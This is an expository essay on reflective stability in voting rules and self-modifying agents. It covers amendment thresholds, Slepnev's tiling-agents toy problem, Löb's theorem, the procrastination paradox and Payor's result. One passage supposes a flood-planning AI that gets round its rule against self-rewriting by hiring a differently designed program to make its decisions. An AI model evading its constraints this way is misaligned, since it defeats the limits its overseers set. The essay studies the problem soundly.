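The more familiar combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds for amendments can fail. Suppose five of sixteen voters each support 1% of changes and the other eleven each support 99%. The eleven want to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions, and they have enough votes to do so because two thirds of sixteen is just under eleven.

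The amendment threshold gives little protection if it is lower than the threshold for ordinary decisions. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, a proposition to lower it to 55% passed with 53.4% of the vote, too little to approve a school bond under either threshold.

A higher amendment threshold can also protect a rule when the voters already know which proposal a rule change would affect. The 2002 draft describes eight voters, of whom three support 1% of changes, two support 49% and three support 99%. The ordinary threshold of five is self-stable when they compare rules in advance. Now suppose a proposal is one vote short, with the support of both middle voters and two of the three who usually want change. Lowering the threshold to four would let it pass and do the middle voters almost no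 harm in future votes. The third voter who usually wants change opposes this proposal but may still vote for the lower threshold, because it will help with later ones. The lower threshold would then have five votes, enough to adopt it unless amendments need six.

Stability can still exclude some ordinary rules when amendments require unanimity. A rule then fails only if every voter prefers the same alternative to it, so this condition is close to non-rejection. In the example with five voters, it excludes rules 1 and 5. How much it excludes depends on how far the voters disagree. Only simple majority is stable if all five support the same share of changes, while every rule is stable if their favorite rules range from 1 to 5. If S is greater than the number of voters, no amendment can pass, so every rule is stable whatever the voters prefer.

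### Can the agent amend its amendment rule?

Under Barbera and Jackson's definition, stability depends on whether the voters would change s, but not on whether they would change S. They credit Randy Calvert with pointing out that there could be another rule for amending the pair (s, S), another for amending that rule, and so on. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1962, asking of any rule for constitutional decisions, "How is the rule itself chosen?" Barbera and Jackson say that Buchanan and Tullock then avoided it by concentrating on decisions that have everyone's consent.

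Adding a level doesn't help if it is easier to change than the level below. Suppose the same five criteria use s = 3 and need S = 5 votes to change s, but only three votes to change S. The first three criteria favor s = 2. They can lower S from 5 to 3, then use the new S to lower s to 2. When voters can plan ahead like this, the lowest threshold in the chain determines how many votes it takes to change s.

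The chain can end with a rule that governs its own amendment. Barbera and Jackson say that using a pair of rules effectively assumes this, with the same S applying at every higher level. The European Union's draft constitution contained such a clause, which let the European Council decide unanimously that ministers no longer had to be unanimous in a given area.

A unanimity rule can prevent its own repeal if the criteria account for effects far enough ahead. In the example, the fourth and fifth criteria would lose if s fell from 3 to 2, so they have a reason to veto any proposal to lower S. But lowering S doesn't affect any ordinary decision until the lower S is used to change s. A criterion that counts only a proposal's immediate effects would be indifferent to lowering S and might let the proposal pass.

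Alternatively, the chain can end with a rule that nobody may change. If the agent can rewrite all its own code, something outside the agent has to enforce that rule. The rule then survives because the agent can't choose an alternative, and we can't infer that the agent would keep the rule if it could.

Even a well-protected amendment rule may give little protection, because ordinary decisions can be used to bypass it. Gafni objects that governments can do this with decisions about budgets, appointments and emergencies, turning the higher rule into a "dead letter". Suppose the planner may rewrite itself only if all its criteria favor the change, but may award a contract if most of them favor it. It could then hire a program designed only to protect homes to run the flood defenses. The planner's code would be unchanged, but a program with a different design would be making the decisions. To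 prevent this, the amendment rule would have to cover every action that hands decisions to another system. The planner would also need a way to decide which actions those are. If it used its ordinary rule for that, the same majority of criteria would be enough to exempt the contract.

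## Can stability be defined for a program that only accepts or refuses successors?

The flood planner could bypass its amendment rule by hiring a contractor. Slepnev's toy problem, from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, rules this out because its programs can only accept or refuse chocolate and accept or refuse a successor after reading its code. A program is a *winner* if it accepts chocolate and so does every later program in any chain of accepted successors, and a *loser* otherwise.

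The definition of a reflectively stable property applies to these programs even though they rank nothing. Being a winner is stable by definition, since a program that accepted a loser would be a loser. The difficulty is writing a winner that accepts itself and a wide range of other winners.

Slepnev gives each program an oracle that reports whether a statement is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. We can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can prove statements about programs and about what PA itself proves. We also need to assume PA is sound, meaning it proves only true statements.

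Slepnev proposed the first five rules in this table, and Wei Dai proposed the last. All six programs say yes to chocolate.

| Program | Accepts a successor if | Is it a winner? | Does it accept itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | Never | Yes | No |
| Copier | The successor's code is identical to its own | Yes | Yes |
| Prover | PA proves that the successor is a winner | Yes | No |
| Conditional prover | PA proves that if the conditional prover is a winner, so is the successor | No | Yes |
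| Step-counter | PA proves that the successor can't lose in fewer steps than the step-counter | Yes | Yes |
| Subset program | PA proves that the successor says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that the subset program accepts | Yes | Yes |

The refuser never accepts a losing successor, but only because it refuses every successor, even a faster version of itself. The copier accepts itself but refuses a copy with one blank line removed. The copier resembles the earlier design that always picked itself by name. A copier that refused chocolate would also accept itself.

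### Löb's theorem

The prover is a winner, because it accepts only provable winners and PA proves only true statements. But it refuses itself because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem states that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it also proves S. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove this for every statement S. nLab's *Löb's theorem* presents the theorem as a method of proof, in which we can show that a statement is provable by proving it on the assumption that it is provable.

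Suppose S is "0 = 1". Then "if S is provable, then S is true" means that PA never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1, by Löb's theorem. A consistent PA therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three conditions on provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of lecture notes on logic, sets out:

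- **P1:** If PA proves A, it also proves that A is provable.
- **P2:** PA proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable.
- **P3:** PA proves that if A is provable, then "A is provable" is provable.

Suppose PA proves "if S is provable, then S". Using Gödel's technique for self-reference, we can construct a statement L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". PA can then reason as follows:

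1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable, because it is equivalent to L.
2. "L is provable" is also provable, by P3.
3. S is therefore provable, by P2. Since we supposed that PA proves "if S is provable, then S", S follows.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove "if L is provable, then S", which is equivalent to L. So PA proves L.
5. PA then proves that L is provable, by P1. Together with step 4, this proves S.

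### Accepting too little and accepting everything

To see why the prover refuses itself, let R be any program that says no to chocolate.

1. Suppose the prover accepts itself. Then PA proves that the prover is a winner.
2. Winners accept only winners, so PA proves that if the prover accepts R, then R is a winner.
3. The prover accepts R exactly when "R is a winner" is provable. So PA proves "if 'R is a winner' is provable, then R is a winner".
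4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that R is a winner. But R is a loser, and PA proves only true statements, so the prover can't accept itself.

The conditional prover is meant to avoid this by requiring a weaker proof, only that the successor is a winner if the conditional prover is. Slepnev borrowed the idea from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. In those games, Löb's theorem can help two programs prove that they will both cooperate.

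The conditional prover accepts itself, because "if the conditional prover is a winner, then the conditional prover is a winner" is trivially provable. Unfortunately, it also accepts every other program. Let Y be any program, and let S be the statement "if the conditional prover is a winner, then Y is a winner".

1. If S is provable, the conditional prover accepts Y.
2. If the conditional prover accepts Y and is a winner, then Y is a winner too. So if S is provable, S is true.
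3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves S, and the conditional prover accepts Y.

The test is vacuous because S is true for every Y. The conditional prover accepts R and is therefore a loser, which makes the "if" part of S false, and an "if A, then B" statement is true whenever A is false.

### Counting the steps

A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. The steps count handovers. A reader who took them to mean steps of computation suggested a successor that would run the original program to the end and then refuse chocolate, but that successor loses in one step however long it runs.

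The step-counter accepts Y if PA proves that, for every number n, if the step-counter can't lose within n steps, then neither can Y. It therefore accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. To see that it is a winner, we start with its answer to the chocolate question:

1. The step-counter says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step.
2. PA is sound, so no successor the step-counter accepts can lose in one step either.
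3. The step-counter therefore can't lose within two steps, so neither can its successors, and so on for any number of steps.

The argument that defeated the conditional prover fails for the step-counter. If the step-counter accepts Y and can't lose within n steps, we can conclude only that Y can't lose within n − 1 steps, because the handover takes one. Applying Löb's theorem in PA would require the conclusion for all n steps.

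PA can't prove that the step-counter is a winner, even though the step-counter accepts itself. If PA could, it would prove that the step-counter refuses R, and therefore that there is something PA doesn't prove. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, PA would have proved its own consistency. We are confident in the step-counter because we assume that PA is sound, which the step-counter can't check.

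The test also depends on the program that applies it, so the rule preserves winning only if that program already wins. A version of the step-counter that answered no to chocolate would lose in one step. Every successor would do at least as well, so it would accept them all.

Wei Dai's subset program doesn't count steps. It accepts successors that say yes to chocolate and accept only programs it would accept itself. The subset program meets both conditions, so it accepts itself. It is also a winner, because any program that one of its successors accepts is one the subset program would accept too, so every program along the chain says yes.

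Slepnev found a program that the step-counter accepts and the subset program refuses, but left it as a puzzle. One solution involves two programs, V and W, that use the oracle to check whether PA is consistent. W outputs yes to chocolate only if PA is consistent, and it refuses all successors. V always outputs yes to chocolate, and if PA is consistent, it accepts only W.

PA proves that V is a winner, because V accepts W only when W outputs yes. The step-counter therefore accepts V. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that W outputs yes, and the subset program refuses W. Since V accepts a program that the subset program refuses, the subset program refuses V too.

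With the subset program, the range of acceptable successors can shrink at each handover but never grow. The step-counter lets it grow, since it refuses W but accepts V. Both programs preserve winning, but they don't preserve the ability to improve, because they accept the refuser, which would end all further change.

### Tiling agents

Slepnev's problem is a simplified version of one that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed in 2013. The announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals. They refined the work at two workshops, one with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano.

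In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, an agent acts only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal or change nothing important. A parent can see that a child with the same rule will act only on a proof. To approve the child, however, the parent must conclude that the child's actions will be safe, which requires trusting whatever the child proves. If both use the same theory, Löb's theorem blocks this inference, just as it stopped the prover from accepting itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

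Simply adding an axiom that the theory is trustworthy makes the theory inconsistent. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows the danger with a less formal example, the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants someone to press a button eventually, no matter when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice again. It reasons that its future self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that someone will press the button either way, so it can wait. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

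An agent that uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. The limitation that stops it from approving a harmless copy of itself also protects it from the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares warn that any solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

One partial solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ add the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ do the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites the chain reaches T₀ and has to stop.

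Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory trusts the next, so there is no limit on the number of rewrites. This trust covers only statements that a condition holds at every time, and a computer must be able to check the condition at any given time. "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" could be such a condition if a computer can simulate the environment.

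Demski and colleagues used probabilities to avoid the obstacle, building on a point Stuart Armstrong made in 2013. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one system that used probabilities for this purpose was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

### Approval relative to a default

Fallenstein and Soares also replaced the fixed goal with a comparison. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a separate component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggested action only if it comes with a valid proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Nobody has to trust that component, because the agent checks every proof.

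Building a successor is one of the actions this component can suggest. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, lists what the agent must prove before it can approve a successor of the same kind:

- The successor will take its own default action unless it has proved that another action is at least as good.
- The successor's default is at least as good as the agent's.
- Whatever the successor proves is true.
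- The action will in fact install the successor.

If both agents use the same theory, Löb's theorem again prevents the agent from proving that the successor's proofs are true. The requirement about installation is easier to relax. Suppose the agent's default is worth 5, the successor's default is worth 6, and a failed installation is worth 1. If the installation works 90% of the time, attempting it is worth at least 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so the agent can approve it. If it works only 75% of the time, the guaranteed value is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75, which is less than the agent's default.

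This method uses expected utility but doesn't need a complete ranking. The flood planner could require a proof that an action is, on average, no worse than the default for either homes or wetland. If the successor never does worse than its own default on either measure, and that default is no worse than the planner's, then the successor is no worse than the planner's default. "No worse on either measure" is transitive and still holds after averaging, unlike "not strictly preferred", which made the chain of comparisons fail in the earlier proofs.

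This gives the planner a minimum standard, but the planner may still get worse. Suppose its default scores 2 for homes and 2 for wetland. A planner with design C, which scores 4 on each, may approve design A, which scores 3 on each, because A still scores higher than the default.

We could try to prevent this by making "stay as I am" the default, which is roughly how Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works. But according to Fallenstein and Soares, such a machine can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine might approve any action, including the best one by luck. So it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is, and it needs that proof before it can rewrite itself.

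### Proofs that will exist later

The prover fails because it would have to prove now that all its future proofs will be right. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) suggests that it prove the weaker claim that whenever it accepts a successor, there will be a proof that the successor is safe. Payor credits the idea to a post from 13 years earlier.

Payor calls a program good if it accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that can be proved good in this same sense. Payor's program accepts chocolate, and it accepts a successor Y exactly when there is a proof that Y is good.

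To accept itself, this program needs a proof of two statements:

1. It says yes to chocolate. This is true by construction.
2. Whenever it accepts Y, there is a proof that Y is good. This is simply the program's rule for accepting Y.

Both are easy to prove, so the program accepts itself. It never has to infer that Y is good from the existence of a proof that Y is good. We make that inference from outside the program by assuming that the theory is sound, and it follows that every good program is a winner.

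Payor's program is the same as Wei Dai's subset program. Payor's program accepts exactly the successors that can be proved good. So "Y is good" means that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that Payor's program accepts. Payor's program accepts Y exactly when this can be proved, which is the subset program's rule.

Payor also gives an example of an acceptable program that the rule refuses. This program, which we can call the double prover, accepts Z if PA proves that "Z is good" is provable. If PA is sound, the double prover accepts the same successors as Payor's program. But Payor's program can accept the double prover only if PA proves that whenever "Z is good" is provably provable, it is provable. Suppose Z refuses chocolate, and let S be the statement "'Z is good' is provable". PA would then have to prove "if S is provable, then S", and by Löb's theorem it would also prove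 S. But Z isn't good, so S is false and a sound PA can't prove it.

Payor's definition refers to itself, and a commenter worried that several properties might satisfy it. Payor's program would then trust exact copies of itself but not variants that used another version of "good", which would make it little better than the copier. The commenter later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem rules out multiple solutions. Suppose two properties, good₁ and good₂, satisfy the definition, and let E be the statement that a program has good₁ exactly when it has good₂.

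1. If E is provable, then a proof that a program is good₁ can be turned into a proof that it is good₂, and the reverse.
2. The definition mentions the goodness of successors only by asking whether it is provable. So if E is provable, the two definitions agree about every program, and E is true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves E.

Programs that use different versions of "good" therefore accept one another. This result holds because the definition requires a proof. If we defined a good program simply as one that says yes to chocolate and accepts only good successors, we could call the copier good or not good without contradiction. The original definition of a winner avoids this ambiguity by referring to chains of successors.

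### Is this more than copying?

Payor offers evidence that the new rule isn't just a roundabout way of accepting copies, since the program accepts the prover and everything the prover accepts. Payor's argument for this works for programs that accept a successor only after finding a proof or finishing a calculation, so it doesn't apply to V, which accepts W because PA does *not* prove a contradiction.

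It is hard to say exactly what counts as mere copying. Slepnev's follow-up, *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*, describes an agent that must answer a series of increasingly hard mathematical questions, without time to answer them all in advance, and name a successor after each one. The agent first ignores the question and looks for a program B that would provably earn the highest total score if every copy of the agent let B make its decisions. The B it finds answers each question by searching for a proof in PA, then names the original agent as its successor. That agent finds the same B again, and the cycle repeats.

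This agent seems to meet every requirement, because it answers questions it couldn't have answered in advance and reproduces itself each time. Slepnev still considered it cheating but could not name a principle that would exclude it. The agent also accepts some small changes, such as removing an inefficiency that provably doesn't affect which B it finds. Slepnev concluded that the next version of the problem should require agents to improve themselves, not just reproduce, but he did not know how to formalize that.

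### A fixed property in place of a utility function

In Slepnev's problem, a fixed property partly replaces the expected utility used in the earlier proofs. The program judges successors by this property, and because the standard covers everything the successors might accept, the program doesn't need to predict which successors it will meet. The property also can't be lost through a chain of approvals, unlike the planner's scores, which fell over a series of unranked swaps.

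The property doesn't specify how a program should deal with risk. In the discussion of Payor's post, a reader suggested accepting a small chance of failure at each handover, as long as the chances shrink fast enough. If the first handover has a 1% chance of failure and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total risk is at most 2%, however long the chain. Payor replied that we would then need a reason to trust the probabilities.

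These proofs don't determine which property the program should preserve. Replacing "yes" with "no" throughout the subset program's rule gives a program that always refuses chocolate and accepts only successors whose whole chain refuses it too. This program accepts itself for the same reasons the original does. The preserved property is therefore a reflective degree of freedom, like the goals of Gandhi or the paperclip maximizer, and someone outside the program has to choose it.

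That person also has to state the property completely, because a successor may change anything the property leaves out. If the property is only that the program says yes to chocolate, a winner could be useless at everything else. The property must also be one that a program can prove. Fallenstein and Soares consider formal logic a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code but a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. Whether a successor says yes to chocolate is a fact about its code, but whether it preserves the wetland also depends on the weather.

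Even with the right property, the program has no way to choose among the successors it accepts. The subset program accepts an exact copy of itself, a faster version and the refuser, and nothing in its rule favors the faster version. Suppose it chooses at random, and a tenth of the acceptable successors at each handover are refusers. The chance that it can still change after ten handovers is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

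To do better, the program would need a way to compare acceptable successors. A utility function would work, but the program would then no longer just accept or refuse them. A partial order would let it prefer the faster version when that version is no worse in any other way. The flood planner could use an accept-or-refuse test to exclude designs that fall below a minimum for homes or wetland, then use its partial order to choose among the rest, though some pairs would stay unranked.
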